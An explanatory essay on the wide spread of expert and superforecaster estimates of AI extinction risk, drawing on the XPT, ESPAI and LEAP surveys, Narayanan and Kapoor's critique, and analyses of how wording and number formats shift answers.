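# What the wide spread of expert estimates of AI extinction risk shows about their reliability

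## The estimates and the argument drawn from their spread

An extinction estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction by a given date, for instance "3% by 2100". The scenarios behind these estimates mostly involve people failing to control AI systems that surpass human abilities. In conversation, people often call the figure p(doom). Many of them use it for the broader risk of existential catastrophe, which means either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Someone can consistently give 15% for an existential catastrophe and 2% for extinction, so estimates that seem to conflict are sometimes about different events.

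An estimate of extinction risk from AI is a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects extinction to happen. An insurer can estimate a driver's yearly chance of an accident by counting accidents among thousands of similar drivers, but there are no earlier human extinctions to count. Nobody would be left to check the estimate after an extinction, and survival to 2100 would not refute an estimate of 3% or even 30%.

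Most of the systematic evidence in this debate comes from three projects. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were domain experts, who know a field such as AI, biosecurity or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament as rewarding both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments about long-term dangers, including AI.

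AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has sent the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) repeatedly since 2016 to researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction alone.

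In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the general public in repeated waves over three years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the ninth wave, which included a question about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. This is again a broader event than extinction.

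Well-known individuals also give estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many such people give no timeframe and do not mean the same thing by "doom".

Governments and campaigners cite these figures because a number lets them rank one danger against another and weigh it against the cost of acting. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) observe in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would make AI a top priority for any society that believed it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of AI researchers signed in 2023, ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war but gives no probability, which makes it harder to use for such comparisons.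 Surveys do give probabilities, and the press repeats them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a run of headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Officials also cite such figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a personal p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, which Narayanan and Kapoor report bewildered experts.

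In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned publicly that the race toward self-improving superintelligence risked human extinction. Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, was among those who backed the warning, and Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes him as speaking of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon. A listener could take that phrase to mean 2% or 40%. Within days, BNN Bloomberg reported in *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) that growing numbers of lawmakers were calling for regulation. By the end of the month, Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, had reported a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. But the mathematician Klainerman (2026),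 in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, called it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone.

### Terms

The spread of a set of estimates is how far apart different people's answers to the same question are. Subtracting one estimate from another is a poor way to measure it. The gap between 0.01% and 1% is about one percentage point, as is the gap between 50% and 51%. But 1% is a hundred times 0.01%, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while hardly anyone would plan differently for 51% than for 50%.

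Odds and log-odds deal with this. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, a probability of 1% about −2, and a probability of 0.01% about −4. On this scale, 0.01% and 1% are about 2 units apart, while 50% and 51% are less than 0.02 units apart.

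A prior is the probability a person starts from before weighing the evidence. Suppose two residents of a building hear the fire alarm. One has sat through years of false alarms and starts from a 1% chance of a real fire. The other knows that welders are at work in the basement and starts from 20%. Both agree that the alarm is ten times as likely to sound if there is a fire as if there is not. This factor of ten is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, and each resident multiplies their odds by it. The first goes from odds of 1 to 99 up to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, and stays in bed. The second goes from 1 to 4 up to 10 to 4, about 71%, and leaves. Their estimates differ because they started from different priors, not because either made a mistake in the arithmetic.

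Noise is variation between judgments that has no connection with the truth. A teacher's marking is noisy if the same essay gets 62 before lunch and 70 after. Bias is an error in the same direction that a group of judges share, as when five kitchen scales from one factory all read 20 grams heavy. The difference matters for pooling, which means combining several people's probabilities into one number. Averaging many marks for the essay will remove much of the noise, but the average of the five scales' readings will still be 20 grams too high.

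Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen, so testing it requires many forecasts with known outcomes. A weather forecaster who has said "30% chance of rain" on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rained on about thirty of them.

The last term, "informative", matters most in what follows. An estimate is informative when learning it should change a careful outsider's own probability. This is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A garden thermometer that is often five degrees out is unreliable, but a reading of 35°C is still a good reason to go out without a coat. If the needle were stuck, the thermometer would be uninformative even when its reading happened to be right.

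### The argument

The argument from spread to unreliability runs as follows.

1. Informed people give extinction estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.
2. Estimates so far apart cannot all be near the truth.
3. No available test shows whose estimates are near it.
4. Discussion among the forecasters did not settle the matter.
5. So nobody should rely on the numbers.

Both the tournament and the survey support the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the 75th-percentile AI expert forecast and the 25th-percentile superforecaster forecast in the XPT differed by at least a factor of 100. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, finds that the middle 90% of ESPAI answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

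The second premise looks like simple arithmetic. If the right answer is 1%, then 0.01% and 50% are both far off. The premise also requires a meaning of "the truth" that fits a one-off event, which will either happen or not. The natural choice is the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach from all the evidence now available.

The third premise rests on the lack of past extinctions against which to score forecasters, and on the possibility that skill at other questions may not carry over. The existing record also favours neither group, since the Forecasting Research Institute found superforecasters and domain experts about equally accurate overall on 38 short-range questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The usual evidence for the fourth premise is the XPT's report that "few minds were changed", together with the Institute's follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on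 AI risk*, which describes a project that brought eleven sceptical and eleven concerned participants together in the spring of 2023 to find out why they disagreed.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who write about the limits of prediction. The central claim of their 2024 essay for policymakers is that forecasts of existential risk from AI are "far too unreliable to be useful for policy". Their argument is longer than the five steps above and relies less on the spread of estimates than one might expect.

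Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count past cases, as insurers do. This requires a reference class, a set of earlier events similar enough to learn from, and they find none for AI extinction. People have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in estimating whether superintelligent AI will arrive or whether humans would lose control of it. Another way is to deduce the probability from a trusted model. This works tolerably well for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. AI risk depends on technological progress and governance, for which no comparable theory exists.

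That leaves personal judgment, or what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They mention the spread almost as an aside, saying that such guesses "unsurprisingly" vary by orders of magnitude. The numbered argument starts from the spread, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that the numbers have no basis and then treat the spread mainly as a result of that.

Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that track records cannot identify trustworthy forecasters, because extinction is too unlike the events on which forecasters are scored, and because scoring rules barely penalize someone who overstates very rare dangers. Pooling the estimates does not remove a bias that the forecasters share, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect an upward one, because people who believe that AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk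 are more likely to take up forecasting. Finally, they argue on grounds of political legitimacy that a state owes its citizens an explanation for burdensome restrictions.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection depends little on the spread. If every forecaster said 3%, the numbered argument would lose its first premise, but they would still object, perhaps more strongly, since they predict that future estimates may converge merely because forecasters anchor on published medians. Spread still matters in their essay. They borrow from Friedman and Zeckhauser the idea that confidence in a probability depends partly on how narrow the range of reasonable opinion is, and they say AI forecasts do poorly by that measure.

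They do not object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise or to companies using the results, and they largely accept that a unique event can have a probability. Their objection is empirical, and they acknowledge that it could stop applying one day, though they do not expect it to.

### Three conclusions that often run together

"Nobody should rely on the numbers" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

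The mildest conclusion drawn from the spread is that a single expert's estimate is unreliable. If a minister asks one expert and hears "20%", the minister should not treat 20% as the risk, because another expert might have said 0.5%.

A much stronger conclusion is that the group's estimates carry no information. If that were true, a careful outsider who read every answer from the XPT and ESPAI should not change their own probability at all.

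Another conclusion is that the estimates are unfit to justify policy. An estimate can fall short of the standard for justifying policy and still be informative. An anonymous tip, for example, may rightly make a detective more suspicious of someone but be too weak for a judge to sign a warrant.

If the group's estimates carry no information, the other two conclusions follow easily, but the reverse is not true. Every guess at the number of sweets in a jar may be far off while their average is close, so even if individual estimates are unreliable, the group's may still be informative.

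Narayanan and Kapoor officially argue only for the conclusion about policy, but several of their remarks go further. They write that forecasters have no special knowledge that makes their hunches more credible than anyone else's, and that the XPT medians mostly reflect how much different samples of people "fret about AI". Taken at face value, these remarks imply that the estimates carry no information, or at least none about AI.

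### The rival reading

Others conclude from the same spread only that evidence is scarce. When it is, estimates depend mostly on priors, and people with different priors end up far apart even if they all reason well, like the two residents after the alarm. Strong further evidence, such as smoke under the door, would bring both residents close to certainty. On this view, the spread reflects the state of the evidence more than how well the experts reason.

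Among survey researchers, Katja Grace, who runs ESPAI, comes closest to stating this position. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, Grace writes that experts' predictions vary so widely that "they must each be fairly inaccurate on average", but adds that this doesn't show whether their aggregate judgment is good.

Grace also thinks the guesses are informative because the survey disproved a reassuring claim, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Outsiders who relied on that claim ought to reconsider, however rough the individual answers are. Grace and colleagues write in the 2023 survey paper that researchers' predictions are not a reliable guide to objective truth but can be "one important piece of the puzzle". *The AI Risk Spectrum* takes a firmer position and treats subjective estimates as important inputs to policy, even though they cover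 nearly the whole scale.

Both camps think that evidence is scarce and suspect that forecasts mostly reflect the priors people arrived with, but they disagree about what those priors are worth. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a prior only a hunch if it has no reference class or theory behind it. Grace replies that policy has to rely on somebody's guesses, since a decision to rush a technology or to regulate it is already a bet on how the future will go. She argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever happens to be deciding. Even so, AI Impacts does not ask governments to act on the exact figures. Grace advises treating them as rough estimates and responding with urgent, more dedicated analysis, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would have policymakers ignore survey averages altogether.

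## How far the estimates differ and how to measure it

Expert estimates of AI extinction risk differ widely. The size of the spread depends on who answered, which event and date the question named, and how one measures it. Changing the measure can even reverse a simple comparison, such as which of two groups disagrees more internally.

### Three measures and a panel of five

Suppose five people estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and their answers are 0.001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%.

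The range is the distance from the lowest answer to the highest. Here it is just under 50 percentage points, or 4.7 orders of magnitude, since 50% is 50,000 times 0.001%. It depends only on the two most extreme of the five answers. It also tends to grow with the size of the panel, because adding a person can increase it but can't reduce it.

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers, from the one a quarter of the way up the ordered list to the one three quarters of the way up. In the panel these are 0.1% and 10%, which differ by 9.9 percentage points, or a factor of 100. This measure shows how far apart fairly typical members are, regardless of the most extreme answers.

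The standard deviation uses every answer and measures a typical distance from the average. It is the square root of the average squared difference between each answer and the average. The panel's average is 12.2% and its standard deviation is about 19 percentage points. The standard deviation of the base-ten logarithms of the answers is about 1.65 orders of magnitude.

Squaring gives the most distant answers most of the influence, but which answers are most distant depends on the scale. The 50% answer accounts for 77% of the sum of squares in percentage points, while the 0.001% answer accounts for 55% of it on the logarithmic scale. The table shows the effect of making one of these two answers more extreme while leaving all the others unchanged.

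| Measure | Original panel | Lowest answer falls to 0.00001% | Highest answer rises to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range, percentage points | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Range, orders of magnitude | 4.7 | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Interquartile range, percentage points | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Interquartile range, orders of magnitude | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation, percentage points | 19 | 19 | 35 |
| Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | 1.65 | 2.35 | 1.71 |

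A standard deviation measured in percentage points mostly reflects disagreement among people who think the risk is high, while one measured in orders of magnitude mostly reflects disagreement among people who think it is low.

The better scale depends on the purpose. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should use percentage points, because expected deaths are proportional to the probability of extinction. A rise from 10% to 50% adds far more expected deaths than a rise from 0.001% to 0.1%. Someone studying why people disagree will do better with log-odds, because the same evidence shifts everyone's estimate by the same amount on that scale.

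Log-odds and the logarithm of the probability are nearly equal for small probabilities but differ sharply near certainty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists 99.9%. The two figures are less than one percentage point apart, and their ratio is close to 1. But the odds differ about tenfold, at 99 to 1 and 999 to 1, because the implied chance of survival falls from 1% to 0.1%.

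Answers of exactly zero cause a worse problem, since zero has no logarithm. If the panel's most optimistic member had said 0%, the interquartile range would not change, but the logarithmic range and standard deviation would become infinite. An analyst could drop the zero, leaving four answers with a standard deviation of about 1.0 orders of magnitude, or replace it with a stand-in of one in a quadrillion, which gives about 5.4. Several people in the XPT did answer zero, so anyone measuring the spread of its estimates on a logarithmic scale has to make this choice.

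### The tournament's answers

XPT participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or cut the world's population to below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For 2100, the median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of the AI experts' answers ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, or about 1.7 orders of magnitude. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter said 1% or more. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the superforecasters' lower quartile is at least a factor of 100 below the AI experts' upper quartile, which would put it at 0.12% or less.

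It is hard to establish how many people these figures represent. One published breakdown of the 169 participants lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but the raw data contain answers from 88 superforecasters to the question about human extinction from AI by 2100. The breakdown probably has the two numbers swapped, since 89 superforecasters and 80 experts would fit the data.

Most of the tournament's experts did not specialize in AI. Only 29 AI experts answered the 2100 question, and the others included 14 nuclear specialists and 15 people who study existential risk in general. Medians from such small groups shift easily. Among the 21 AI experts who also filled in a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast was 2%, compared with 3% for the full group. Among the 78 superforecasters who did so, it was 0.225%, compared with 0.38%. These medians are lower because some people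 did not fill in the survey, not because anyone changed their answers.

The extremes are very far apart. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's raw data, covers 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100. Seven of them were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. The analysis calls such answers unreasonable, because nobody can be infinitely confident of human survival, but supposes that these forecasters just meant an astronomically low risk. It leaves the zeros out and converts the rest into a constant yearly risk over the 78 years from 2023 to 2100:

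yearly risk = 1 − (1 − risk by 2100)^(1/78)

The lowest remaining answer was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ a year, or roughly one in 100 billion by 2100. The highest was 3.19% a year, or about 92% by 2100. The answers therefore span eleven orders of magnitude.

That figure is accurate, but a handful of extreme answers determine it. Without the top and bottom 5% of the non-zero answers, the estimates run from about one in a million to 37% by 2100. The ratio between the yearly risks at those two points is 489,000, or 5.7 orders of magnitude, so the outermost tenth of these forecasters account for about half of the eleven orders. Even without them, informed people still differ by several orders of magnitude.

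A graph with percentages on the axis hides much of this spread. Half the superforecasters' estimates cluster near zero and seem to agree, although some of them differ by a factor of a million or more. On a logarithmic axis, that cluster stretches into a long tail. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' answers for 2100 lie fairly evenly along the same axis between one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 generalists on existential risk had no real outliers, and their estimates differed by only one or two orders of magnitude.

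The logarithmic scale also shows wide disagreement about the next few years, where one might expect more agreement than about the rest of the century. The AI experts' estimates of the chance of AI extinction by 2030 cover about ten orders of magnitude, and the superforecasters' interquartile range is wider for 2030 than for 2100. In percentage points, the disagreement about 2030 almost disappears. The median was 0.02% among AI experts and 0.0001% among superforecasters, so at least half of each group said 0.02% or less.

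This may be partly because people disagree about when dangerous AI could exist. Someone who expects it in the 2060s and someone who expects it before 2030 might both say 5% for 2100, but for 2030 the first might say one in a billion and the second 3%. Few people have practice telling one in a million from one in a billion, which may also contribute. Estimates from members of the public who answered the same questions were about as spread out for one date as for another.

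Forecasters also seem to disagree more about AI than about nuclear war, but this depends on how answers of zero are treated. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* leaves them out and gives a ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles of 489,000 for AI extinction and 5,760 for nuclear extinction, a difference of nearly two orders of magnitude. Ten of the 161 nuclear answers, more than 5%, were zero, so including them would make the 5th percentile zero and the ratio infinite. The AI ratio would stay finite because fewer than 5% of the AI answers were zero, so nuclear war would have the wider spread by this measure.

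The interquartile range avoids this problem, and it also shows that the superforecasters disagreed somewhat more about AI than about nuclear war. The nuclear experts are an exception, since they disagreed slightly more about nuclear risk, but there were only 14 of them. The data support little more than the conclusion that the spread is somewhat wider for AI.

### What AI researchers say

ESPAI has far more respondents than the XPT. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The table shows the results that Grace and colleagues report.

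| Cause of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 19.9 points |

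The median estimate was higher for loss of control than for AI advances in general, even though loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in disaster. The wording presumably caused this.

In each row the mean is two to three times the median. This happens when most answers are low and a minority are very high, because a few answers of 70% or 90% raise the mean without moving the median. On the question about AI advances in general, one standard deviation below the mean is −7%, which is not a possible answer, so "16%, give or take 23" describes researchers' views poorly. A more useful summary is that half of them said 5% or less and that, depending on the question, between 41% and 51% said 10% or more.

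The quartiles can also be roughly worked out from the published figures. If the median is 5%, the lower quartile must be between 0% and 5%, and since the interquartile range is 19 points, the upper quartile must be between 19% and 24%. But the spread in orders of magnitude remains very uncertain. With a lower quartile of 1%, the middle half of the answers would span a factor of 20, and with a lower quartile of 0.1%, it would span a factor of nearly 200. Kauk also found that the middle 90% of answers begins at 0%, and a logarithmic measure can't cover that whole range because zero has no logarithm. The same problem arises in the XPT.

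Asking more people did not narrow the spread. In 2022, 149 people answered the general question, and their answers had a standard deviation of 22.1 points and an interquartile range of 19. A year later there were nearly nine times as many answers, and both figures were about the same. The standard error, which measures how far the sample's mean is likely to be from the mean for all such researchers, fell from about 1.8 points to about 0.6. It fell because it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. Grace and colleagues warn that the 2023 confidence interval for their timeline forecasts is likewise narrower because the sample was larger, not because researchers had come to agree.

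The XPT's confidence intervals can also be mistaken for the spread of opinion among its forecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* commented that the intervals for total extinction risk look narrow, with the superforecasters' upper bound only about twice the lower. Another reader replied that the intervals are for the group's median estimate, so they can be narrow even when the members disagree enormously, especially if many people round to the same figure.

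The median also tends to change little when different people take part. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey, and critics suspect that worried people were more willing to answer. In its methods FAQ, AI Impacts reports that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. It also considers a pessimistic case in which the least concerned 5% drop out before the end and the least concerned 5% of the remainder skip the question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is also 5%. The mean, however, depends heavily on how many people in the upper tail took part.

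### Newer surveys

AI Impacts ran another round of ESPAI in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, Kauk used human answers from 2023 for comparison.

Kauk asked 241 language models ESPAI's general question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of that among the researchers. Kauk does not treat this agreement as independent confirmation, because the models probably repeat what people have written about the risk, including published polls.

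In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on AI safety and other existential risks, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The question did not mention AI, so it covers every cause, and it includes outcomes in which humans survive. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility. People who think these risks are remote are also unlikely to work on them or attend such a meeting.

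The summit attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. That interquartile range of 36 points is three times the 12 points of the XPT's AI experts, so by this measure the attendees disagreed much more. On a logarithmic scale, they disagreed only about a third as much, because 50% is 3.6 times 14%, or about half an order of magnitude, while the middle half of the XPT's AI experts spans 1.7 orders. Both descriptions are correct. None of the attendees thought the risk was tiny, but they disagreed about whether disaster was a serious possibility or the most likely outcome.

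The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of LEAP's ninth wave, conducted in May and June 2026, gives median forecasts of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The median expert forecast for 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasts with almost any spread could produce these medians. For example, the median would be 2% if every expert said 2%, but also if nearly half said 0.01%, nearly half said 60% and one person in the middle said 2%. The written rationales do show disagreement. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident of that.

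Another recent survey is even harder to compare with the XPT. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a Harvard University event, the audience's mean answer to an adapted version of ESPAI's general question was 50.5%, with the median in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the difference from ESPAI partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

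The University of Queensland (2026) reports that experts think 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk are each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if nobody acts within five years. But a catastrophe in that study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy, all of which fall far short of extinction.

### Disagreement within groups and between them

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the XPT, reports that specialists were more pessimistic than generalists, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', a gap of 0.9 orders of magnitude.

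The middle half of the AI experts' estimates spans 1.7 orders of magnitude, nearly twice the gap between the experts' median and the superforecasters'. The two groups also overlap a good deal. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower figure than the median superforecaster, since the experts' lower quartile was 0.25%. Multiplying every expert's odds by the same factor to make the two medians match would leave the experts' disagreement with one another unchanged on the log-odds scale. A theory that explains only why AI experts worry more than superforecasters would therefore leave most of the spread unexplained.

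The gap between the medians also shrinks for later dates, from a factor of 200 for 2030 to about 36 for 2050 and 8 for 2100. Part of the gap may come from who joined each group. According to comments quoting the full report under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to the same comments, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A different set of AI experts might have produced a median closer to the superforecasters' or further from it.

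A single number for spread cannot show whether estimates form one broad group or two separate ones. The most common answers at the summit were between 20% and 29%, but a second cluster was at 50% and above, and nine of the 59 people said 70% or more. Field found a similar division in the beliefs of 111 AI experts, who tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they cannot. Field's respondents rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities, so the result doesn't prove that extinction estimates have two peaks. It is still a reason to look at the whole distribution where one is available.

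Comparisons between topics also depend on the scale. In its announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute described experts and superforecasters as furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. For AI extinction by 2100, the median was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a gap of 2.6 points. For nuclear extinction, the medians were 0.55% and 0.074%, a gap of about half a point. But the experts' median was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war, so on a logarithmic scale the two groups disagreed almost as much about nuclear extinction as about AI extinction.

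## How wording and number format change the answers

Some of the spread may come from question wording rather than from differences in belief. Everyone in a single survey reads the same words, so the wording adds spread only when people respond to it differently, for instance when one person rounds to 5% and another writes 3.2%. If the wording lowers everyone's odds by the same factor, the estimates fall but stay just as far apart in log-odds. Wording can distort comparisons between surveys more, because two groups with identical beliefs can give different medians if they answer different questions.

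### Percentages and "1 in X"

The largest known effect comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The institute asked 912 college graduates, recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific, about the same dangers as the tournament's forecasters. When answering in percentages, they gave median estimates of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates.

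In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates then filled in X in the phrase "a 1-in-X chance". This time the median estimate was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

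The first median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The AI median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. In a population of eight billion, those two AI estimates correspond to 160 million expected deaths and about 270.

The ratio between the two medians hardly changed. The median estimate for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the one for extinction from AI when the graduates answered in percentages, and twice as high when they used the "1 in X" format. They seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers, but to have known very little about how likely either was.

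The Forecasting Research Institute switched from percentages to odds and also added the examples, so the result can't show which change mattered, though some accounts attribute the fall to the switch to odds. Separating the two effects would take four groups, with each format tested with and without examples. A reader of the institute's announcement proposed a similar test. One group would see the lightning and president examples with their probabilities given as percentages, while another would use "1 in X" but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five.

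Some evidence suggests that the format matters by itself. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), which advises on presenting numbers to the public, says that people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". Someone who wants to express a faint worry would therefore choose a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. The graduates' answers changed in this direction, but the effect seems too weak to account for a factor of 600,000.

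The examples probably account for much of the effect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes a further test in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. Karger suggests they may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say the risk is very low. If they only mean "very low", their number depends mostly on the list they are shown.

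The lower answers aren't necessarily better. A list of lightning strikes and presidential births suggests that extinction is a similarly rare event, which is the point in dispute. Percentages have the opposite fault, because they prompt people to think of whole numbers between 0 and 100. Karger proposed testing the formats on rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings, to see which gives more accurate answers. Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats give more accurate answers for low probabilities, though Karger warned that this might not hold up. Even a format that works well for bee stings might mislead on extinction, because correcting people's tendency to overestimate rare events helps only if extinction really is unlikely.

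### The researchers' survey

AI Impacts deliberately varies the wording of its questions. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, every researcher answered one of the three extinction questions and a broader question. For the broader question, they had to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task will one day exist, and divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

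The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%, the same as for two of the three narrower questions. But the mean was only 9%, compared with between 14.4% and 19.4% for all three narrower questions. One would expect a higher mean, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and disempowerment, and the question assumes that very powerful AI will arrive. The format probably explains the difference. Someone who puts 60% on disaster in this question can see that only 40% is left for the other four outcomes, whereas the narrower questions never mention a good outcome.

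Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be chance given the size of the samples. Asking about "human inability to control" AI produced higher answers, apparently because naming a cause made disaster easier to imagine. Chance is a less likely explanation for this difference, since the rise in the mean is about 2.7 times its standard error and the 2022 round had the same two medians.

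Some researchers think the whole survey leans toward alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part, according to Scientific American. He objected to questions that required respondents to assume that people will build machines that outperform humans, because not everyone in the field accepts this. But of the four questions about extinction or similar outcomes, only the five-outcome question requires that assumption, and it has the lowest mean. He also complained that the survey concentrates on how much to worry, which is harder to test because every version mentions extinction.

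Wording affected the same researchers' answers more when the questions were about dates. AI Impacts asked some of them for the year by which human-level machines would have a 50% chance of existing, and others for the probability that such machines would exist by a fixed year. Grace and colleagues report that the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second 34 years away. The survey also asked when machines would outperform people at every task and when every occupation would become fully automatable. The combined forecasts for an even chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Of the 2,778 respondents, 196 also gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, which is an error because an event cannot be less likely to have happened by 2073 than by 2043.

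Framing therefore affects AI researchers' answers too, but on the extinction questions, different wordings changed the mean and the median by a factor of about two at most. AI Impacts has not tried the format that had a large effect on the public, in which people answer "1 in X" after seeing a list of rare events.

### Round numbers and fifty-fifty

People who give probabilities as percentages tend to choose round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. This rounding can either hide spread in the estimates or create it. Rounding 11% to 10% makes little difference, but below 1% rounding can remove most of the information. Four people who believe 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% might all write 1%, which would hide a thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest estimates. If the person who believes 0.001% writes 0% instead, the disagreement becomes infinite on a logarithmic scale.

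Grace accepts that many answers of 0% and 1% in ESPAI may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. She points out that this has no effect on the median and almost none on the mean. It greatly affects the spread in orders of magnitude, so ESPAI is a poor source for that measure. The XPT is a better one because its participants often used decimals.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in a 1999 paper that many people who write "50" in a questionnaire have in mind the phrase "fifty-fifty" rather than a 50% probability. In everyday speech, that phrase can mean "I don't know". Someone who answers a question about extinction this way counts as extremely worried.

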